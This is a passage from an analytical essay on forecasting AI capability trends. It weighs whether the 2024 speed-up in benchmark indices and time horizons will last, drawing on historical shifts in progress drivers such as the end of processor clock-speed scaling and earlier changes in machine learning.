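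Most plausibly, non-reasoning models improved quickly during 2024, at a rate that GPT-4's early lead had obscured, and reasoning models then added a jump of about 5 points and a somewhat steeper slope. If so, reasoning accounts for less of the acceleration than the comparison of 14 with 6 suggests, and other changes in training account for the rest.

### A temporary speed-up, or a second one?

A comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the speed-up METR measured came from RL compute catching up with pretraining compute, which would produce a temporary spurt under the two-driver formula. The commenter argued that if the catching-up ended soon, it would leave progress less than a year ahead of the old trend. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

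Epoch's index shows no such slowdown yet, though the recovery of pretraining may be hiding one. The record score rose by 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5, and by 15.8 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a similar rate, with frontier models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

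Some observers saw a further break in early 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal version of the index. Outside estimates put the same model roughly on trend on Epoch's version. Todd's best guess was that the results differed because Anthropic's index contains more agentic and coding tasks and high-end mathematics influences Epoch's more. He thought the jump was most likely either a fluke, which could include Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat.

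Later work lends some support to an acceleration at Anthropic. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and says the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the speedup to faster growth in spending and other inputs. The overall frontier has sped up far less, if at all. A company's own trend can steepen sharply as it catches up, while the frontier's trend hardly changes.

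### How far the break extends beyond benchmarks

The three metrics that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, the main targets of RL. Epoch cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Judging by the WeirdML V2 result, the speed-up may not even cover all of programming.

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's best-known graph counts a task as within reach at 50% success and covers only software. He notes that the 80% version has the same general shape at a much lower level. This seriously limits what the horizon can show about reliable work, but it is a weaker objection to the break in the trend, because dividing every horizon by the same number lowers the line on a logarithmic graph without changing its slope. Marcus also thinks that much of the recent progress came from code interpreters,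 checking programs and other software around the model. If so, these tools are another driver that the graph can't separate from the rest.

Naam makes a more direct comparison, using data from inside AI companies. In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that evidence for an AI-driven explosion in progress was missing. His newer figures, from November, show that AI systems succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Time horizons derived from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

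Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The gap is also in the level of the horizon, and a trend can break in the same way at any level.

Naam's claim about growth is more relevant. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. But OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate doubled from March to October on research tasks of two to four hours, and nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight hours.

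We can use METR's success formula to show how both might be true. We treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and solve for the horizon in each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

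The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, between Greenblatt's rates for 2024 and 2025, while the 80% horizon takes about 19 months. The agents got much better at long tasks, but the formula implies that they still failed often on short ones. The 80% figures are rough because they come from extrapolating the curve from tasks of several hours down to 15 minutes. Even so, a forecaster could report rapid or slow progress from the same data, depending on which success rate they chose.

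Success rates depend on the kind of task as well as its length. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A shift in the mix of work could therefore change the average even if the models stayed the same. OpenAI warns that its staff may have delegated different tasks as the agents improved. If those tasks were harder, the figures understate progress.

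None of these internal records begins before 2026, so they can't show whether the trend in progress on real work broke in 2024. They are evidence only about whether the faster benchmark trend since 2024 carries over to such work, and at 80% success it appears to carry over poorly.

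## The move from clock speed to multicore processors

Clock speed was the main driver of progress in processors until around 2004, and enough time has passed since to see what happened to each of the industry's trends. A processor works in steps, one per tick of an internal clock, so a faster clock lets it finish the same program sooner. Intel (2003) compared its first microprocessor, from 1971, with the Pentium 4 of 2001. Clock speed and the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip) had both grown about 20,000-fold, or 39% a year. A forecaster in 2001 had thirty years of evidence that the two rose together. Within five years, clock speed had stopped rising, while transistor counts continued to grow.

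### Dennard scaling

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how smaller transistors could run faster without making the chip hotter. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints their paper. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C · V² · f

C is the capacitance (the charge the transistor must move per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of the transistor to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage by the same factor. The area falls to 0.49, so twice as many transistors fit on the chip. The capacitance falls to 0.7. Each transistor also switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1.43 times as fast. Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or 0.49 of its old value. Power and area have shrunk equally, so each square centimetre gives off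 as much heat as before. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (Shape of Code, 2026) explains that without this balance, adding transistors would eventually melt the chip.

Chip makers did not follow these rules exactly. According to Horowitz (2014), in the 1990s they lowered voltage only roughly in proportion to the square root of transistor size and raised clock speed roughly in proportion to the inverse square of transistor size. The table shows both cases for one generation.

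| Change per generation | Dennard's rules | Practice in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor area | × 0.49 | × 0.49 |
| Supply voltage | × 0.70 | × 0.84 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.43 | × 2.04 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.49 | × 1.00 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1.00 | × 2.04 |

In practice, then, heat per square centimetre doubled with every generation. *System Drivers* (2001), part of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a joint plan by more than 800 contributors from around the world, attributed the doubling of clock speed to two sources. Faster transistors raised it by a factor of about 1.4, and so did splitting the processor's work into shorter stages, so that less had to be done in each clock cycle.

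*The End of an Era in Processor Evolution* describes how processor efficiency, the work done per clock tick, grew tenfold a decade until it levelled off. Chip makers then raised clock speeds by up to 100-fold a decade to keep performance growing at about that rate. Rising clock speed therefore partly replaced an earlier driver. Faster clocks kept performance on trend, which hid the change, but they also brought chips close to the limits of cooling much sooner.

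### Leakage and the end of Tejas

Lowering the voltage further would have reduced the heat, but leakage prevented it. A transistor switches on at its threshold voltage. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor below its threshold still lets a little current through, and that current grows exponentially as the threshold falls. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) gives the roadmap's projection that, in high-performance chips, the threshold would fall from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.05 volts in 2007 and the leakage current would rise a hundredfold.

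Current also leaked through the insulating layer under the transistor's gate because that layer had become extremely thin. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* describes transistors that gave off heat even when switched off, with their most crucial parts only five or six atoms thick.

Supply voltage stopped falling at around 1 volt. If voltage stays the same while transistor dimensions shrink to 0.7 times their previous size and clock speed rises by a factor of 1.43, power per transistor doesn't fall, and heat per unit of area doubles. Even if clock speed stays the same, heat per unit of area rises by 43%, before counting leakage.

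Intel had scheduled a new Pentium 4 chip, code-named Tejas, for 2005. In May 2004 it cancelled Tejas and a related server processor, as Burt (2004) reported in *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*. Intel also brought forward its dual-core processors, which put two complete processors on one chip, by 12 to 18 months. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributes the decision to trouble with high frequencies and power consumption. Intel's spokesman told IT World Canada that engineering difficulties did not cause the cancellation and that dual-core chips made more business sense. The two accounts are compatible if heat had made a faster single core a poor product.

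Two cores made better use of area and power than one. Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb, held that a new core design took up two to three times the area of the old one but ran only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Two copies of the old core would take up twice the area and could do up to twice the work. If engineers lower a core's clock speed and voltage by 20% each, the power formula gives a switching power of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the original. Two such cores use about as much power as the original core and do up to 1.6 times the work, but a program that can use only one core runs 20% slower.

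### What the roadmap projected

The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) projects the fastest on-chip clock speeds through 2016. The delivered speeds below for 2001 and 2004 are for Intel's chips and come from *The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2005). The later ones come from a Wikipedia article, quoted in *Dennard scaling* (jpluimers, 2025), that puts clock speeds at about 4 GHz (4 billion ticks a second) from 2005 on. A few specialised chips ran faster, such as IBM's mainframe processors at just over 5 GHz.

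| Year | Projected in 2001 | Delivered | Projected ÷ delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | 2.0 GHz | 0.8 |
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 3.4 GHz | 1.2 |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | about 4 GHz | 1.7 |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | about 4 GHz | 2.9 |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | about 4 GHz | 4.8 |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | about 4 GHz | 7.2 |

Clock speed had been doubling about every two years, and extending that rate from 2001 would have given roughly 300 GHz in 2016. The roadmap instead analyzed the two sources of clock speed separately, shorter stages of work and faster transistors. It correctly concluded that makers could not keep shortening the stages for much longer. It therefore projected that clock speed would rise only as fast as transistors improved, by about 17% a year from 2007 to 2016, the historical rate for transistors. The projection was still wrong because makers could not run the faster transistors at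 full speed without overheating the chip.

The same roadmap's chapter on system drivers calculated that processors built in the existing way would exceed their packaging's power limits more than 20-fold by the end of the period. It also projected that the number of cores would double with each generation. The engineers therefore foresaw both the power problem and the next driver in 2001, but their clock projections didn't account for the power problem.

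A study posted on the forum LessWrong, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, found that the clock projections remained far too optimistic until the 2007 edition. That edition was the first to list power among the reasons for slower clock growth. It started from 4.7 GHz and cut the long-range growth rate from 17% a year to 8%, which would still have brought clocks to 9.4 GHz by 2016, more than twice the actual speed.

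In the roadmap's defence, its figures were targets for suppliers as well as forecasts, and its introduction calls it a serious mistake to read every number as sure to happen. Industry insiders were asked for the LessWrong study whether the old figures reflected failed prediction or ambition. Only Dennard addressed the question. He replied that he couldn't separate wishful thinking from hard facts and that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

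Kahng also showed a pessimistic scenario from 2000 that assumed no innovation beyond smaller transistors. In that scenario, clock speed doubled every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. Starting from 0.6 GHz in 1999, this gives 1.7 GHz in 2005, half the speed Intel had already reached, and 4.8 GHz in 2014, close to the actual figure. Anyone who checked it in 2005 would have rejected it as far too low.

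### Which trend broke?

The answer depends on which kind of performance we measure. For performance on a single program, the usual source is Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture*, whose sixth edition gives growth rates by period. For highly parallel work, the table uses the performance growth of the slowest machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which the list's compilers reported in 2014.

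| Quantity | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 39% a year, 1971–2001 | close to the old rate for at least a decade |
| Clock speed | 39% a year, 1971–2001 | about zero from 2005 |
| Performance on a single program | 52% a year, 1986–2003 | 23% to 2011, 12% to 2015, then 3.5% to 2018 |
| Entry-level supercomputer performance | 90% a year, 1994–2008 | 55% a year, 2008–2014 |

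Transistor counts stayed on trend, clock speed levelled off, and single-program performance began growing more slowly, then slowed further. At 52% a year, single-program performance would have grown more than 500-fold from 2003 to 2018, but at the rates in the table it grew about ninefold. Supercomputer performance kept growing at its old rate for several years after clock speeds stalled, because users had long written programs for many processors at once. Supercomputers also gained from adding more chips, so their growth exceeds what multicore chips alone achieved.

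Even the single-program figures are open to interpretation. Hennessy and Patterson put growth before 1986 at about 22% a year, almost the same rate as from 2003 to 2011. A forecaster with data only from 1986 on would see the trend break in 2003, while one with the longer record might see the end of an unusually fast period. The later figures also overstate single-core progress, because from 2007 the fastest test results came from compilers that automatically split some of the work between cores.

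### Amdahl's law

The new driver helped only with work that programmers could divide. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, described the limit in 1967. If a share p of a task can run in parallel and the rest cannot, n cores speed up the whole task by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If a task takes 100 minutes on one core and is 95% parallel, 95 minutes of the work can be split among cores and 5 minutes cannot. Sixteen cores cut the 95 minutes to about 5.9, so the whole task takes about 10.9 minutes and runs about 9.1 times as fast. Even with unlimited cores, the task would still need the other 5 minutes, so it can't run more than 20 times as fast.

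| Cores | Half parallel | 95% parallel | 99% parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| 64 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 39.3 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 20 | 100 |

The early gains from adding cores are a poor guide to the later ones. For the task that is 95% parallel, going from one core to four multiplies the speed by 3.5, or by 1.87 for each doubling of cores. A forecaster who extended that rate to 64 cores would expect a 42-fold speedup, but the correct figure is 15-fold. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, in which the parallel share is larger. That is true of weather simulation, for example, but it doesn't help someone waiting for the same small task to finish.

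In 2005, most programs used only one core. Sutter, who chaired the committee for the C++ programming language, told programmers that they would have to redesign their software to keep benefiting from new chips. For decades, the same program had run faster on each new processor, which he called a free lunch. He expected larger on-chip memory to keep helping existing programs, but additional cores to help only programs written to use them. Such programs are difficult to write because parts that run at the same time can interfere with one another in ways that ordinary tests miss.

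### The limits of multicore and the turn to specialised chips

Heat also limited multicore processors. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, modelled the next five generations of chips, to 2024. Doubling performance every generation would have made the last of them 32 times as fast. Even with the roadmap's optimistic assumptions about transistors, they found an average speedup of only 7.9 times on a standard set of parallel programs. The shortfall came partly from Amdahl's law and partly from limits on power. In the last generation, more than half of the chip would have to stay switched off at any moment, and they called this idle part dark silicon.

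Their model covered general-purpose cores and graphics-style multicore chips but not circuits built for a single kind of task. The 2001 roadmap already put such circuits at up to 10,000 times the efficiency of a general-purpose processor, because they spend almost no energy on fetching and interpreting instructions. Google later built one for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017) reported that it ran 15 to 30 times as fast as contemporary general-purpose and graphics processors, with 30 to 80 times the performance per watt.

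Neural networks were well suited to this hardware because most of their computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, which divides easily among thousands of small circuits. A 2005 forecast of the computation available to AI, based on single-program performance, would have been far too low. But part of the gain from specialised chips comes only once, from removing the overhead of a general-purpose processor. After that, improvement again depends on better transistors, better algorithms or more chips.

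### How far the comparison with AI holds

Multicore processors and longer AI reasoning both moved part of the burden of improving performance to users. Intel's customers had paid for a faster clock once, when they bought the chip, but multicore chips required additional work from their programmers. With longer reasoning, AI users pay more and wait longer for every answer. Their burden is lighter, however, because they don't have to redesign anything and prices have been falling, whereas dividing a program among cores remained difficult.

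The gains also came to depend on the task. A faster clock sped up nearly every program, whereas extra cores speed up only work that can be divided among them. The move from pretraining to RL similarly concentrated the gains in work that a program can check. Amdahl's formula applies to projects that people share with AI. If a model makes 80% of a project ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes only 3.6 times as fast, but a benchmark drawn entirely from that 80% would show a tenfold gain.

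Chipmakers and AI developers left their old drivers for different reasons. Leakage and heat are physical limits, while the best evidence on pretraining suggests that developers chose to shift toward RL because they could get more from it for the same money. Cost also limited clock speed, which makes the contrast less sharp. Sutter mentions that Intel ran faster chips in its laboratory with impractical amounts of cooling. But each extra gigahertz required a steep increase in power, and spending more could not change how transistors leak. In AI, GPT-4.5 showed that a developer willing to pay for a larger pretraining run could still lower the loss.

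The two shifts had opposite effects on the overall trend. Growth in single-program performance fell by more than half after 2003, while Epoch's index of AI capabilities began rising faster in 2024. Part of the reason is that RL started from a tiny share of training compute, so at first it could grow without adding much to the total, whereas doubling the number of cores took twice as many transistors from the start.

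Clock speed also never resumed its old growth. In 2007, Intel introduced a new insulating material that reduced leakage through the gate, but current still leaked below the threshold voltage, and clocks stayed near 4 GHz. Pretraining at OpenAI, by contrast, began to improve again in 2026 after almost three flat years. In mid-2025, a forecaster who reasoned from the history of processors would probably have predicted that pretraining would not recover. To avoid that mistake, she would have needed to ask whether more money or better methods could restart its progress, which she could not have determined from the flat trend line alone.

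## Earlier changes of driver in machine learning

The main driver of progress in machine learning has changed several times. Forecasters can treat those changes as a reference class, a set of similar past cases that shows what usually happened. A case qualifies if researchers have documented the change and a single performance measure covers the years before and after it.

The second condition rules out some well-known switches. Machine translation moved from statistical methods to neural networks around 2016, but the main annual contest uses a new test set each year, and scores on different test sets aren't comparable. For chess, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) tracks the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. But that series ends before 2020, when Stockfish, the leading program, replaced its hand-tuned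 evaluation of positions with a neural network. Image recognition and speech recognition meet both conditions. The move from recurrent networks to transformers in language modelling only partly meets them.

### Image recognition

Teams in the annual ImageNet contest trained programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The 2010 and 2011 winners used features that engineers had designed by hand, which were formulas for turning an image into numbers describing its edges and textures. A simple classifier then learned to predict the image's category from those numbers. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, was a deep neural network with 60 million parameters that learned its own features from the images. Its developers trained it on graphics processors (GPUs).

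The errors up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the 2015 error comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). The last column extrapolates the 8.5% fall between 2010 and 2011 to later years.

| Year | Winner | Error | Fall from the year before | Old rate extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | | |
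| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 8.5% | |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% | 23.6% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% | 21.6% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% | 19.8% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% | 18.1% |

If top-5 error on ImageNet had kept falling at the old rate of 8.5% a year, it would have been 18.1% in 2015, about five times the actual 3.57%. If AlexNet had brought only a one-off jump, to 16.4% in 2012, and the old rate had then resumed, the error would have been 12.6% in 2015. On a logarithmic scale, the jump explains a little over a fifth of the gap between 18.1% and 3.57%, and the faster rate after 2012 explains the rest.

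AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures AlexNet's jump in years of earlier progress. The jump equals three years if progress is measured in percentage points of error, four if it is measured by the logarithm of the error, and six if it is measured by one divided by the error. The choice of measure matters because the earlier trend consists of a single year's change. Older contests can't extend that trend, since Pascal VOC, which began in 2005, had only 20 categories.

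Growth in the number of teams can't explain much of the improvement. The contest grew from 21 teams in its first three years combined to 36 in 2014, and the best of many entries tends to be better than the best of a few. But of the 18 teams listed for classification in 2013, 16 beat the 2011 winner and half beat AlexNet, so typical entries had improved too.

Researchers in the contest recognised the switch within about a year. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), AlexNet was the only deep network in the 2012 contest, but the vast majority of entries used one in 2013. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) counts 4 entrants using GPUs in 2012 and 110 in 2014. By 2017, the benchmark had little room left for improvement. The winning error fell to 2.25% that year, well below the 5.1% of a trained human annotator, and *Introduction to Computer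 Vision* (2026) reports that the classification contest then ended.

### Speech recognition

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. Researchers score speech recognition systems on it by word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong. Older systems used a statistical model called a Gaussian mixture to estimate which speech sound each short slice of audio contained, and a second model to assemble the sounds into words. Deep networks replaced the Gaussian mixture.

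Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) report in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* that the error rate fell from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000 and 15.2% in 2004, which they call the height of the old method. By 2015, several groups could reach 12 to 14% with much simpler systems built on deep networks, and IBM reached 8.0%.

Between 2000 and 2004 the error fell by 5.8% a year. A forecaster in 2004 who knew nothing about deep networks could have extended that rate to 2015 and predicted an error of 7.9%, almost exactly what IBM achieved. The average fall from 1995 to 2004 was 10.9% a year, and extending that rate would have given 4.3%, which is much too low. The close match is partly luck, because it depends on the period chosen and the 2004 result comes from a different evaluation.

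This case therefore supports the view that a long trend can consist of one driver taking over from another. But about seven years separate the 2004 result from the first large gains from deep networks on Switchboard in 2011. The error may have fallen steadily in between, or it may have stalled for years and then dropped quickly.

The old method also remained useful. IBM's 2015 system used a Gaussian-mixture model to match the audio to the transcripts before training its networks, much as RL now starts from a pretrained model.

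Saon and colleagues extrapolated from past trends and expected systems to match human accuracy, then estimated at about a 4% error rate, within ten years. Seventeen months later, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported an error rate of 5.8% for Microsoft's system and 5.9% for professional transcribers. IBM's *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) disputed the claim of parity because expert transcribers who worked carefully made fewer errors. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) gives their error rate as 5.1%.

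By January 2020 the error had fallen to 4.7%, as Tüske, Saon and colleagues (2020) reported in *Single headed attention based sequence-to-sequence model*. The forecast was therefore too cautious if judged by either of the newer human figures, but it had not yet come true if judged by the figure it used. A year later, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) wrote in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* that their new record practically reached the benchmark's limit.

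Speech researchers took about three years to accept deep learning as the new driver of progress. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, date the change from a 2009 workshop to a 2012 paper in which four leading laboratories agreed that deep learning would bring major advances. This was before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, so a forecaster who followed only image recognition would have missed the earlier evidence from speech recognition.

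### From recurrent networks to transformers

Before 2017, language models were usually recurrent networks, most often a type called an LSTM. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. A transformer instead compares each token directly with the earlier ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute the change from LSTMs to transformers saved. They trained small models of both kinds and compared the compute each kind needed to reach the same loss. If an LSTM needs compute C and a transformer needs C/f, the transformer's advantage is f.

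The transformer's advantage grows with compute. Apart from the irreducible loss, the error of each kind of model falls roughly as a power law in compute, but the transformer's falls more steeply. The advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute that models used in 2017, it was about 77-fold.

Most other innovations gave the same small saving at every scale. An earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues had put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues account for 3,360 of that:

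| Source | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

A single change of architecture supplied most of the efficiency gain that researchers could explain, and that gain kept growing for years because companies kept buying more compute. A forecaster who saw efficiency improve every year might have credited a steady supply of new ideas instead.

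The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compare a modern transformer that uses only part of its network for each token with two older designs as compute grows. Its advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. Extending the first trend would therefore overstate future savings for a developer who already uses transformers.

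These figures are extrapolated from transformers with at most 29 million parameters to models trained with vastly more compute. Few people have tuned LSTMs at large scale, so better settings could narrow the gap. Some earlier studies found that architecture hardly changes how steeply the loss falls with compute. The experiments show how a switch of architecture can affect efficiency, but they don't measure how performance changed over the years, so they can't show whether the trend in language-model loss broke in 2017.

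### Training compute

Compute is an input to progress, and the record of its growth covers a much longer period than any benchmark's. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022 and found three trends.

| Trend | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5-fold |
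| Deep learning, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3-fold |
| Large-scale models, late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3-fold |

Around 2010, compute began growing faster, with no visible jump. Extrapolating the old rate over the next twelve years would have underestimated compute by a factor of about 370,000. The change in late 2015 was mostly a jump. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and other models from large companies used 10 to 100 times as much compute as ordinary models of the time. The new trend then rose more slowly than the old one, though the slower rate may be noise because it is based on only 16 models. Ordinary models continued at their previous rate.

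Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 as the start of the deep learning era because researchers were by then training large models on GPUs and some deep networks were already beating their rivals. Many people would choose 2012, the year of AlexNet, but that barely changes the doubling time. The boundary between large-scale models and the rest is less certain. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then set a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice, and they say they aren't confident in the distinction.

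Whether a change is a level shift or a slope change greatly affects a forecast. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez fitted a single line to compute from 2012 to 2018 and found a doubling time of 3.4 months. Extended for four years, that rate implies almost 18,000-fold growth, but the large-scale trend grew about 29-fold over four years. Sevilla and colleagues think the earlier estimate was so high partly because one line had to climb from the ordinary models to the large ones, which would mean that Amodei and Hernandez mistook a level shift for a slope change.

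### Comparing the cases

| Switch | Measure | Rate before | Jump | Rate after | Time until recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks in images, 2012 | ImageNet error | falls 8.5% a year | 31% below the old trend | falls 40% a year to 2015 | about 1 year |
| Deep networks in speech, about 2011 | Switchboard error | falls 6% a year, 2000–04 | hidden by the gap in the data | falls 11% a year, 2015–20 | about 3 years |
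| Transformers, 2017 | Compute saved against an LSTM | none, since the LSTM is the baseline | about 8-fold at small scale | grows 63% a year | unknown |
| Deep learning, 2010 | Training compute | grows 1.5-fold a year | none visible | grows 4.3-fold a year | about 8 years |
| Large-scale models, 2015 | Training compute | grows 4.3-fold a year | 10- to 100-fold | grows 2.3-fold a year | about 6 years |

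The last two recognition times end with the 2018 and 2022 analyses, so they measure how long it took to document the new trend, which people inside the companies knew about sooner.

Of these cases, only image recognition shows a clear jump in performance followed by a clearly faster rate of improvement. The 2024 break in Epoch's index most plausibly has the same shape, but it was far less extreme. The index went from about 8 points a year to about 14, while the rate in image recognition rose almost sixfold on a logarithmic scale. Progress in speech recognition looks unbroken from 2000 to 2015, and it sped up afterwards only in comparison with its slowest years. Single-program performance on processors improved more slowly after the driver changed. The cases therefore don't support a standard correction for forecasters to apply whenever a driver changes.

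### How often technological trends jump

AI Impacts looked at technology more widely, from ship sizes to superconductors. It measured each new record by how many years early it arrived. If a quantity had grown by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in 5 years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts classed jumps of more than 10 years as substantial and jumps of at least 100 years as large. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

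Of 38 trends in 21 areas, 20 had a substantial jump and 15 had a large one. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events caused all of these jumps. For example, the increase in energy released per unit of weight from the first nuclear weapons matched about 7,000 years of earlier progress. Grace, who co-wrote the study, adds another five events that caused robust jumps equal to 10 to 100 years of progress (Grace 2020).

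These shares are too high to apply to an ordinary trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty for sudden advances, and then pursued the ones with usable data. They followed no formal procedure and call the result a loose upper bound. A separate count on LessWrong, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumed that a third of them would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 8% instead of 32%. (A yearly probability would also depend on how many years each series covers.)

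The bigger difficulty is that AI Impacts looked for much larger jumps than the changes of driver that matter here. AlexNet equaled at most six years of earlier progress, so by its standard it isn't even a substantial jump. The 2024 jump in Epoch's index equaled about nine months. Both changed forecasts a great deal because AI forecasts usually cover only a few years.

Some of the study's trends also changed slope, which a count of jumps can miss. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before the first jet-propelled car and by 164 miles per hour a year after it, yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of a line through the whole history. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. When aircraft speed made a 19-year jump in 1956, its growth also rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year.

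### Weaknesses of the reference class

All the machine-learning cases are successes. If a promising method had failed to replace hand-designed features, nobody would have plotted ImageNet errors before and after it. Stalls can also be hard to see in the data because researchers publish fewer records when a method has stopped improving, which may be one reason for the gap in the Switchboard series. These cases therefore probably overstate the chance that a successor arrives in time and works.

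The table also has fewer independent cases than rows. Deep networks trained on GPUs explain the changes around 2010 in images, speech and training compute, so those three rows describe one event. That leaves three separate switches, which would be weak evidence even if the trend had steepened after all of them. If only 37% of switches steepened a trend, three in a row would still do so by chance 5% of the time.

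A change of driver looks sharper on a narrow benchmark than it would in a broad index. ImageNet covers one task, and nearly every team changed method within two years. An index built from many tasks would mix fields that changed early with fields that changed late or not at all, which would spread the jump over several years. Narrow tests can also overstate how far the gains reach. The Microsoft system that matched transcribers on Switchboard had an error rate of 11.0% on calls between friends and relatives, almost twice its rate on Switchboard.

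People drew all these boundaries in hindsight. AI Impacts generally accepts a new, faster trend only at its third data point, which is a reasonable guard against flukes. ImageNet produced one result a year, so a forecaster following that rule would have kept the old rate until the 2014 contest, when the winning error was about a third of the 19.8% expected at that rate.

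## Models that stack S-curves

A technique often improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as it approaches a limit. On a graph, this improvement forms an S-curve. In *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), the management consultant Richard Foster argued that industries progress by moving from one such curve to the next, and that leading firms lose their position because they stay on the old curve too long. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same idea to explain exponential growth in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which describes five generations of computing hardware, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Each took over as the one before it reached its limits, so computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially even though no single technique sustained that growth. *Innovation Trajectories within the Support of Decisions* (2012) describes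 a similar pattern across engineering, with long periods of small improvements and occasional upheavals that start a new curve.

Adding S-curves together gives exponential growth only under particular conditions. Suppose three techniques each contribute

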